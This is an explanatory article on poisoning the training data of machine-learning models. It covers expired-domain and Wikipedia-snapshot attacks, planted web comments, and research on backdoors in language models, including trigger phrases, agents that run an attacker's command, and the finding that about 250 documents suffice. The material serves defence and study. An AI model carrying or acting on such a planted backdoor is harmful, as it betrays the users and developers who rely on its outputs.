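# Training-data provenance and the security of crowdsourced labels and third-party data

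## How training data reaches a model and who can change it

Training data is the set of examples a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from, such as captioned photographs, web pages, sensor readings and answers that paid workers have rated. Few developers make all of it themselves. They scrape it, buy it, download it from public repositories or pay outside workers to label it, and each route lets someone outside the organisation write something the model will learn from. According to *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency issued with the FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, an attacker who can manipulate the data can also manipulate the logic of the system built on it.

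Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Later targets include image classifiers and large language models, and the data supply chain has become longer and harder to oversee.

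### From a photograph to a model

A developer building a classifier to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs might add a photograph of a stop sign from a local motoring club's website to the training set.

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and every user of a list downloads the images afresh. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) explain in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that maintainers do this because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Users trust that each address still serves the image the maintainer saw, perhaps years earlier. The site's owner can change the image before it is downloaded, and so can anyone who breaks into the site or buys its domain after the owner lets it lapse. Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl instead publish periodic copies of the pages themselves. Users of these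 copies trust that they contain no vandalism that moderators had yet to revert when the copy was made.

The software used to collect data can also affect what ends up in a dataset. When Carlini and colleagues logged requests to domains that ten image datasets point to, 77% of the traffic carried a browser identification string that is built into the download tool img2dataset. Most people who download these datasets therefore seem to depend on a single program that neither they nor the dataset's maintainer wrote. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) describe a less obvious kind of write access in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*. Changing a routing rule in the ingestion software can alter a dataset's composition even if the sources and the training code stay the same.

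Next, a labeller, who is a person or a program posing as one, assigns labels, ratings or rankings to the data. The labeller who receives the photograph can label it "stop sign" or anything else the form allows. Whoever writes the instructions can affect more labels, since telling labellers to mark damaged signs as "other" changes the label of every damaged sign in the set, even when every labeller does the job correctly. The developer trusts that the labeller looked at the photograph and is the person named on the account.

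Developers often ask several labellers about the same item and combine their answers into one label, a step called label aggregation. If three workers choose between "stop" and "speed limit", and each errs independently one time in ten, a majority vote is wrong about 2.8% of the time. This figure no longer holds if one person runs two of the three accounts, because that person can decide the label alone. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many independent users, workers or devices.

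Filtering then removes duplicates, spam and material of low apparent quality. The developer sets the thresholds, and the next team tends to treat whatever survives as clean. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how far that trust holds for text that an outsider posts as a comment under somebody else's web page. They estimated the inclusion probability, the chance that material placed at a source ends up in the final training set, as a product:

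P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The site owner controls the first factor, the crawler's operator controls the second, and the model developer controls the third. The researchers found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 sampled pages. They planted comments only in their own copies of the pages. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the pages carrying those comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%. This is probably an overestimate, because the first factor counts every page with a detected comment section, including those that require a login. Pages with their ordinary comments left in place passed the filters at a rate of 7.2%, a difference that Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. Planted text can pass because the filters check whether a page looks like good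 text.

Administrators, contractors with access and anyone who has their passwords can access the data in storage. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in early 2026 attackers published a malicious release of LiteLLM, an open-source library for calling language models, and that the release copied out cloud credentials and login keys. Such credentials may well allow someone to write to a data store as well as read from it. The training team trusts that the file it loads is the one somebody approved.

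Training is the last step, and the organisation running it can change anything. Some customers supply their own data but hire a third party to train on it. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning research, notes that these customers never see what data the trainer really used and can only check the finished model's accuracy on examples held back for testing. Buyers of ready-made models are even further removed from training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in models, notes that they often have little or no view of the original data and pipeline.

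### Where language models take in data

A language model passes through several rounds of training, and different people supply the data for each.

Pretraining is the largest stage of training. The developer runs billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, through the model and adjusts its parameters so that it predicts each next token better. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same objective on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, which teaches the model to respond as an assistant.

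Preference training uses preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those judgements, then adjusts the language model to score well on it. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the pairs. Some developers add another round of reinforcement learning in which an automatic check, such as whether a command produced the right output, replaces the human judge.

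Anyone who can post on the web can try to get content into pretraining data. Sources disagree about how exposed post-training data is. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, describe it as "usually privately curated and safe", an assumption they needed because their experiment tests whether poison from pretraining survives clean later training. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that fine-tuning data often comes from outside contractors, and that an attacker could become one. NIST makes a similar point about fine-tuning and preference data that developers deliberately gather from many people. Private collection keeps out people who can only post on the web, but it does little to stop an attacker who is hired to produce the data.

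### What the attacker is after

Attackers want different things from a poisoned model, and their aims determine how easily a developer will notice.

An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, degrades the model's overall performance. In an example from the survey by Cinà and colleagues, planted examples rotate the boundary a road-sign classifier draws between stop signs and speed limits, so it starts to misclassify stop signs in general as speed limits. NIST considers such attacks usually detectable because they lower accuracy on ordinary test data.

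A targeted attack changes the result for only a few chosen inputs, such as a particular photograph of a junction, so overall accuracy stays almost the same. NIST calls these attacks notoriously challenging to defend against.

A backdoor is behaviour planted by poisoning that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger. The trigger might be a small sticker on a sign or, for a language model, an odd phrase. Ordinary tests do not contain the trigger, so a poisoned model passes them. Hu and colleagues poisoned the pretraining data of three small language models and then trained each into an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

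A backdoor attack does not always require control of the data a model receives after training. In the same experiment, one of the triggers that Hu and colleagues tested was a company's name inside a file path. Such paths can occur on a victim's own machine, so the attacker need not do anything further once the poisoned text is in the corpus. NIST, by contrast, describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later data, since someone has to insert the trigger.

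Papers in this field often report two numbers, the poisoning rate and the absolute number of poisoned examples. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) gives it as *n*ₚ / (*n* + *n*ₚ), where *n* is the number of clean examples and *n*ₚ the number of poisoned ones. The same number of poisoned examples can produce very different rates. For example, 250 poisoned documents make up 0.025% of a million documents and 0.000025% of a billion. The rate also depends on whether a paper counts documents or tokens, since a long page with a short poisoned comment can count as one whole poisoned document but contain few poisoned tokens.

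The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker intended. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% for their largest model with the file-path trigger at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, but they gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt contained the attacker's command. An agent that complied in only 8% of independent attempts would score about 93% on that measure. Their choice is defensible, since a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once, but the figure is not comparable to a single-attempt rate from another paper.

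### Control of inputs, labels or both

In the pipeline above, hardly anyone could change all of the data. The motoring club controls only the picture and the labeller controls only the label, while a vendor that delivers finished examples controls both.

An attacker who controls only labels can flip them, for example by labelling images of stop signs as speed limit signs. According to NIST, degrading a model's overall performance this way may require flipping the labels on a large percentage of the data, but a handful of mislabelled examples can be enough to change the result for a chosen input. Attackers can also create backdoors by changing only labels.

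In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls only the inputs. The label still looks correct to a person, but the picture has been subtly altered. NIST considers this the more realistic threat model in many settings, such as malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures determine whether it is labeled malicious. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples, but changing only the inputs can still be effective. Carlini and colleagues trained an image-and-text model on LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned web images, after replacing 1,000 images in their own copy and leaving every caption unchanged. Altering this 0.00025% of the dataset flipped the classification of the targeted image in 60% of cases.

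Sensors can give an attacker control over a far larger share of the training data. The regression paper argues that high poisoning rates deserve study because training data often comes from networked devices that an attacker can compromise.

### Origin, change and correctness

A developer who asks whether a dataset is safe may be asking about its provenance, integrity or quality. Provenance is the record of where data came from, who handled it and what was done to it. Integrity means that the data has not changed since a stated moment. Quality is whether the data is correct and fit for its purpose. People easily confuse these terms, and official definitions sometimes mix them. The US intelligence community's definition of data integrity, which NSA quotes, starts with how far one can trust data given its "provenance, pedigree, lineage" and only then mentions the absence of unexpected change.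 Writers on attacks use the word in another sense when they call a model's misbehavior an "integrity violation".

The properties come apart in practice.

| Case | Origin known | Unchanged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor's signed file of wrong labels | Yes | Yes | No |
| A photograph that its original host has since re-encoded | Yes | No | Yes |
| An accurate dataset with a matching checksum and no record of who made it | No | Yes | Yes |

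A vendor's digital signature on a data file ties the file to the vendor and shows that nobody has altered it since signing. If a labeller had marked every stop sign as a speed limit sign before the vendor signed the file, the signature would still be valid. The NSA notes that content credentials, which are cryptographically secured records of a file's origin and edits, likewise do not by themselves show whether the content is true.

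The second case is common. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M at its release in 2021 with their own download from August 2022 and found that about 183 million images had changed, well over a third of the set. They examined a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes, and saw nothing that looked malicious. A strict integrity check would still reject all the changed images, including harmless re-encodings. A developer who drops the check to keep these images can no longer detect a malicious replacement among them.

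Developers who are short of data are tempted by the third case, in which a dataset is correct when inspected but has no record of its origin. Without that record, nobody can tell who else contributed to the dataset or changed it, or whom to ask about an error.

### The question of access

Most poisoning research before 2023 assumed that the attacker could already modify the training set. Carlini and colleagues described a very large literature that studied how much damage such an attacker could do, whether anyone would notice, how to defend against the attack and how to defeat the defence, but not how the attacker would get poisoned data into the dataset. They suggested that this gap might partly explain why, to their knowledge, nobody had yet carried out a real attack on a web-scale dataset. Cruder poisoning had happened. Cinà and colleagues count the case of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that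 picked up offensive statements from its users, but Tay was built to learn from whoever talked to it, so those users needed no other way to reach its training data.

Carlini and colleagues assume an attacker with little money or skill and no inside knowledge. The attacker knows which web addresses a dataset contains, because the maintainer publishes the list, and can change the content at some of them, but cannot add an address or alter a caption. Maintainers, curators and the makers of download tools are all assumed to be honest. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker without such a list, who posts widely without knowing which pages a crawler will visit and relies on a small share getting through. A dishonest labeller or data vendor is in a stronger position than either attacker, because the developer pays them to write labels or supply data directly.

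## Planting material in web-scraped datasets

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two ways for an outsider to get chosen content into a web-scale dataset. Split-view poisoning works on datasets that are lists of web addresses. An attacker buys an expired domain on the list and serves different content to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. Frontrunning works on datasets built from scheduled copies of sites such as Wikipedia. The attacker edits a page just before it is copied, so the edit stays in the dataset even if a moderator removes it from the site minutes later. Dataset maintainers have since closed some of the gaps.

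Both attacks depend on a published list or a predictable timetable. The comment posting that Graf and colleagues studied in July 2026 needs neither.

### Buying expired domains

The holder of a domain name leases it, and anyone can register it once the holder stops renewing. Someone who buys a lapsed domain to plant material in a dataset does not need to know when anyone will download the dataset.

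Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could have bought this way. They looked up every domain from two data centres in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record, and as buyable if a registrar also listed it for sale. They excluded domains held by squatters, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and added up the images a fixed budget would cover. The results for six of the ten datasets follow.

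| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) | Downloads per month (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

The text of the 2024 version gives the share available for $1,000 as 0.02–0.79% across the ten datasets, but its table gives 0.01–0.61%. The 2023 version gives the higher range for a budget of $10,000, so the researchers probably carried the sentence over without updating it. The lower range is the one to use.

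The best-known figure from the work is $60, the yearly cost of controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M at 2023 prices. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images. The training experiment on that dataset used only 1,000 images per target, but because an attacker cannot edit captions, the researchers had to find addresses whose captions already contained the label they wanted and replace the pictures there with the target picture. They found enough for all ten of their labels on domains costing less than $1,000 in total.

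The 60% success rate in that experiment means that the model mislabelled about six of ten target pictures. The researchers also tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag ten harmless pictures as unsafe, and this worked for 90% of them. To save money, they ran all twenty attacks in one training run. The model therefore saw about 20,000 poisoned images, or 0.005% of the dataset, while the much-quoted figure of 0.00025% covers a single target. It is reasonable to guess that one attack would work equally well alone, but the researchers did not test this.

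Older URL lists are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already buy expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images for $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, so the domains recorded first had time to expire.

An attack on an old list of image URLs matters only if people still download the images. To measure this, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message instead of an image. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains, requested images from all six domains, and sent at least half of its requests to URLs in that dataset. By this count, more than 800 downloads over six months were open to poisoning. The true number is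 probably higher, since the rule misses anyone who splits a download across several machines.

### The search for real attacks, and the response

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already carried out this attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different images. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain with more than ten images. It belonged to a squatter who answered every image request with an advertisement. An exact comparison of the files turned up two more domains, but in both cases the original owner had let the registration lapse and later re-encoded the images. They found no such domains in LAION-400M.

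This is decent evidence that nobody had bought up domains on a large scale to poison CC-3M or LAION-400M by 2022. The researchers would have missed an attacker who broke into a site without taking over its domain, and their CC-3M search skipped domains with ten images or fewer. For LAION-400M, they could compare pictures only against numerical summaries of the originals, and a careful attacker can alter a picture without changing its summary much.

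After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six of the ten datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that changes whenever the file does) for each image. The researchers also added an option to check these hashes to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. The maintainers of LAION-400M kept the check optional because it also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper, MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, had no hashes.

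Reviewers for the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy objected that the attack exposes no new flaw, because it works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked that protection. The reviewers have a point about novelty, since criminals had long bought expired domains to spread malware or steal data. But hardly anyone uses the protection, which leaves datasets as exposed as if it did not exist, and nobody had measured that exposure before this work.

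In 2025 the NSA and its partners still named split-view and frontrunning poisoning as risks, according to *Global intelligence and cybersecurity agencies issue joint AI data security framework*, a summary by the civil-society project CADE. Reese and colleagues wrote in 2026 that poisoning web-scale datasets is "increasingly practical", and cited the expired-domain work in support. That work describes the state of domains in 2022 and uses prices from 2023. Some of those domains will have been bought since then and others will have lapsed, so the percentages in the table show roughly how large the problem was at the time, and the current figures could be higher or lower.

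### Edits timed before a snapshot

Frontrunning, which means editing a page just before it is copied for a dataset, suits an attacker who can change the page only briefly. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers and automated tools revert most vandalism quickly, so an edit made at a random moment is unlikely to reach a training set. Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so developers train on its published copies instead.

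When Carlini and colleagues studied the English edition, each copy started on the 1st or 20th of the month and took nearly a day. The software copied articles in order of their ID numbers at a steady pace, so the researchers could use the timing of one copy to predict roughly when the next would reach a given article. Their predictions were usually accurate to within about 30 minutes, with an additional average uncertainty of up to 27 minutes about when the software had actually copied the article.

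"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimated how long a malicious Wikipedia edit would last without making any edits. It searched 18 months of edit history, up to June 2022, for comments that editors typically leave when they undo a change. About 32% of the reverted edits had stood for more than an hour. The paper then calculated, for each article, the chance that a malicious edit would be included when software copied the article for a dataset. That chance is zero if the edit comes after the copy is made, and otherwise it is one minus the chance that somebody reverts the edit first. The average across all articles was 6.5%, under pessimistic assumptions about timing and with the edit made at the best moment.

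The researchers present 6.5% as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. It makes more sense as the chance that one timed edit succeeds because, as they acknowledge, an attacker who tried to edit millions of articles in a day would quickly run into rate limits and bans. The true chance is probably higher, because an attacker can pick an article that few people watch, or put the edit back after someone removes it.

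Smaller Wikipedia editions were often easier targets. The researchers repeated the estimate for 35 other languages and found 22 more vulnerable than English. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. A small edition takes less time to copy and changes less between copies, which makes the timing more predictable. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do.

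The effect of a poisoned Wikipedia article depends on how the developer uses it. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later text collection. A false statement can also spread through other products. For example, DBpedia, a database of facts used by question-answering systems, draws on copies of Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues point out that an error in DBpedia could last for months because such databases update slowly.

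### Timing defences

Frontrunning works because the attacker needs to control the page's content for only a few minutes. Carlini and colleagues proposed two ways to make the attack harder.

Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order. An attacker who does not know when the software will reach an article has to keep the edit in place all day. The protected share is then

1 − (average time to revert) / (duration of the copy)

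If reverting an edit takes 2.5 hours on average and the copy takes 24 hours, random order would stop about 90% of malicious edits (1 − 2.5/24). The remaining 10% is not directly comparable with the 6.5% success rate without any defence, because the 6.5% is a lower bound that counts every uncertainty against the attacker, while the 10% uses the plain average. A fairer comparison is with the 32% of reverted edits that last longer than an hour, since an attacker could time an edit to within about an hour. By that comparison, random order would cut the chance of success by roughly two thirds. It would help less against a Sybil attack, in which someone uses many accounts to restore the edit each time a moderator removes it.

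The other proposal is for Wikipedia to take its copy as usual but hold it for a day or so before release, applying any corrections that moderators make in the meantime. It would have to accept corrections only from trusted moderators, because an attacker could otherwise use the delay to delete good material. On the English edition, lengthening the delay from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. A day's delay would hardly make the training set less useful.

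Neither defence helps if moderators don't notice the edit. Small language editions have fewer people watching, and a change that looks reasonable to a person could stay permanently. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that the foundation adopted either defence.

### Comments on other people's pages

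Most pretraining text comes from general web crawls, which no moderators review. In an appendix to the 2023 version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues explain that the buyer of an expired domain can also get new pages into Common Crawl by keeping the site online until the crawler returns. One megabyte of planted text is only 2.5 billionths of that archive, but its share grows if it survives selection into a smaller dataset. In CC-100, a multilingual collection built from Common Crawl, it could make up about 0.001% of the English text and 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia.

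Comment sections let an attacker reach such crawls without buying anything. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance of success with a method they call HalfLife. The inclusion probability of about 0.13% given earlier comes from this method and is the product of 0.034 for the presence of a comment section, 0.719 for conversion to plain text and 0.055 for the filters. The filters are from Dolma 3, the dataset behind the open Olmo 3 models. Simple rules on length, repetition and symbols kept 28.8% of the pages, a check for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest.

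*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* found that 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. For 250 to survive at an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to start with 250 / 0.0013, or roughly 190,000, sampled pages. The introduction to the HalfLife paper gives the probability as 0.15%, but multiplying the factors gives 0.13%. At 0.15%, the attacker would still need about 167,000 pages.

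### How far the estimate holds

The figure of 190,000 pages comes from a probability averaged over all crawled pages, about 97% of which have no comment section. An attacker would skip those. On a page that has one, the chance that a posted comment survives is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%, so 250 surviving comments would take around 6,300 successful posts rather than 190,000.

Planting text through comments is harder still because the 3.4% includes pages that require an account. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues list 372,883 pages with comments, of which 84,429 (23%) let people comment without an account. If that ratio applies to the main sample, fewer than 1% of crawled pages accept anonymous comments, and the inclusion probability falls to about 0.03%. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the appendix covers half as many archive files as the main text but reports about sixty times as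 many pages with comments.

The researchers planted comments in archived pages and posted others to their own local installations of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments. For ethical reasons, they posted nothing on live sites. A default WordPress installation accepted the posts, but a real site may have a spam filter, an owner who approves each comment or a limit on posting speed, and the estimate accounts for none of these. It also starts from pages that the crawler had already captured. A new comment reaches the dataset only if the crawler returns while the comment is still there, and the estimate leaves out the probability of that.

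Graf and colleagues compare their estimate of 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3, and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies. But the first figure is a share of pages before filtering, while the second is a share of the documents that remain afterwards. Filtering cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.7 billion, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on those models. If 0.13% of the crawled documents survived with a planted comment, they would make up roughly 0.9% of the 38.7 billion.

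Correcting the denominator therefore strengthens the comparison, but the comparison assumes that the attacker comments on every page with a comment section. That would be more than eight billion crawled documents, though many are repeat captures of the same page. The comparison helps estimate how much of the training data outsiders can write to, but it poorly predicts what any one attacker could achieve.

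The simplest way for developers to reduce the exposure would be to remove comments during text extraction, but this would also lose useful discussion, such as corrections and answers to technical questions. Extraction software could instead mark comments so that a separate filter can judge them. Filters could also give less weight to pages with open forms, and developers could compare successive captures of a page and treat newly appeared comments with suspicion. Site owners can help by requiring accounts, although they have little reason to protect someone else's training data.

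### Text that does not get through

Graf and colleagues found that online advertising fails almost completely as a way to plant text in Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay an advertising network to place text on other people's pages. Common Crawl saves a page as the server sends it, without running its scripts, and most advertisements appear only after a script has run an auction for the space. Among more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

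Some crawlers run scripts, so the researchers reloaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. About 76% of the slots then held an advertisement inside a separate frame, and browsers keep the contents of such frames apart from the page's own text. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was topic suggestions generated by Google or stray program code. The study excluded sponsored articles and other advertisements that publishers place themselves. These appear as ordinary text, but the publisher can refuse them.

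Some developers now use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, and the wording of planted text also affects whether it survives this step. The researchers planted four kinds of poison in filtered pages and had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each paragraph. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived in 65.3% of the documents, a trigger phrase in 6.7%, and random characters in about 1%. Rewriting therefore removes most of the text that backdoors depend on but usually preserves ordinary-sounding opinions.

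The researchers had GPT-4.1 revise an attacker's comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had passed the filters, but the comments did not survive significantly more often. This makes sense if the filters judge the page as a whole, because a short comment changes the score of a long page very little.

### What planted comments did to trained models

Graf and colleagues tested whether surviving comments would matter by training language models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3. They added short exchanges that favoured one of two competitors, such as Citroen over Renault or Boeing over Airbus. These exchanges made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's choice than to the same statement with the names swapped.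 A model with no preference would score 50%, and models trained without the exchanges scored between 52% and 55%.

At the highest poisoning rate, scores rose by 19 to 21 percentage points at every model size. Larger models were more sensitive to small amounts of poisoned data. At the lowest rate, the smallest model's score rose by 3 points and the largest model's by 11.

Much of this effect disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest rate, leaving it 7.4 points above its clean counterpart. The two largest kept less than 15%, with gains of 0.9 and 2.6 points. The largest model showed no gain when the planted text was not labeled as a question and answer. The researchers tested only 20 held-out statements for each of three pairs of competitors, so a difference of one or two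 points may well be noise.

The fading is encouraging because people mostly use fine-tuned models. But the model, at 1.3 billion parameters, was small by current standards, and the experiment measured only a mild preference between brands. Hu and colleagues found that the backdoors discussed earlier could survive later training on clean data. This difference may arise because fine-tuning has many chances to overwrite a preference that the model expresses in ordinary conversation, whereas clean training examples never contain a backdoor's trigger. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

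The amount of poison is another reason for caution. Each run used only 40 exchanges, and the largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so at the 0.1% rate each exchange must have appeared tens of thousands of times during training. Almost any moderator would take comments repeated that often on real sites for spam.

The lowest rate would also be hard to reach in a full-sized dataset. The main training mix for *Olmo 3* has 5.9 trillion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 59 million. The planted comments in the HalfLife tests averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so an attacker would need around 1.2 million of them to survive. At the 4% survival rate, the attacker would have to post about 30 million comments, compared with about 6,300 to get 250 documents into the dataset. But if the effect depends on the number of poisoned texts rather than their share, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's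 result at that rate would take only about 10,000 surviving comments, whatever the size of the dataset.

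## How much planted text it takes to change a language model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* was published in October 2025 by Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They found that the success of the simple backdoors they tested depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Earlier work on pretraining data had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share, which would make poisoning a language model harder as datasets grow. If a fixed number of documents is enough, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because a larger dataset takes in more of the web and offers more places to plant them.

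### The 250-document experiment

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

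The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers had it continue held-out passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model gives the average token, so random text scores high. They counted the text as noticeably broken if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

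With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, which gave it no visible protection. The backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training in models of different sizes, once they had processed about the same number of poisoned documents.

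Gibberish is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant, since any random output counts as a success, and it does little harm. Models with 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards. The researchers measured these models straight after pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant.

### Count versus percentage

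The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. The table compares that with the number of tokens an attacker would need to control 0.1% of the data, a rate earlier studies often used. The last row uses the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main training mix.

| Training tokens | 250 documents as a share of tokens | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion (600M model) | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
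| 260 billion (13B model) | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| 5.9 trillion (Olmo 3) | 0.000007% | about 3.5 million |

If poisoning a model takes 0.1% of its training data, an attacker has to write about 22 times as much for the 13-billion-parameter model as for the smallest one, and millions of documents for Olmo 3. The amount is the same for every model if poisoning takes 250 documents. But the Olmo 3 row is an extrapolation to a dataset 23 times larger than any in the experiment.

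Souly and colleagues then tested whether the result held for attacks that don't produce gibberish. They took a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued training it on data that included examples in which English text switches to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

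The attack sometimes took many more than 250 poisoned examples. A model adjusts its parameters after each batch of texts, and it learned less from each poisoned example when many were in the same batch. When whole batches were poisoned, the attack took about four batches of 1,024 texts, or roughly 4,000 examples. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. Poisoned texts scattered across the web would rarely land in the same batch in large numbers, which favours the attacker.

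Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers trained GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service to switch to German when given a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples produced a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. They found the same pattern when they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. In a formula fitted to the fine-tuning results, the number of poisoned examples required grows roughly as log log *n*, where *n* is the dataset size. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises log log *n* by only about a quarter.

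The learning rate, a training setting that controls how far each adjustment moves the model, made a bigger difference than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data. Raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed from 90 to 20.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found fine-tuning datasets in which clean data strengthened the poison. Both ways of counting assume that clean data either weakens poison or leaves it alone.

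Researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The resulting model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not. Training longer on only the lists written for Michael had no effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced at most 4% German answers.

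Clarke and colleagues offer an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German. Regularisation, a pressure in training towards small and simple changes, favours linking German to the task. Clean lists contain the same task without German, which leaves the name as the only link. The effect required clean examples that closely resembled the poisoned ones, and unrelated instruction data did not produce it by itself.

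The same thing happened with planted text that anyone could read. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 examples, each answering a request to name a bird with one of 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book. With Michael again as the trigger, the model sounded like a nineteenth-century writer in 8.1% of answers. Adding 20,000 examples that used names from the same book that are still in use raised the share to 71.9%.

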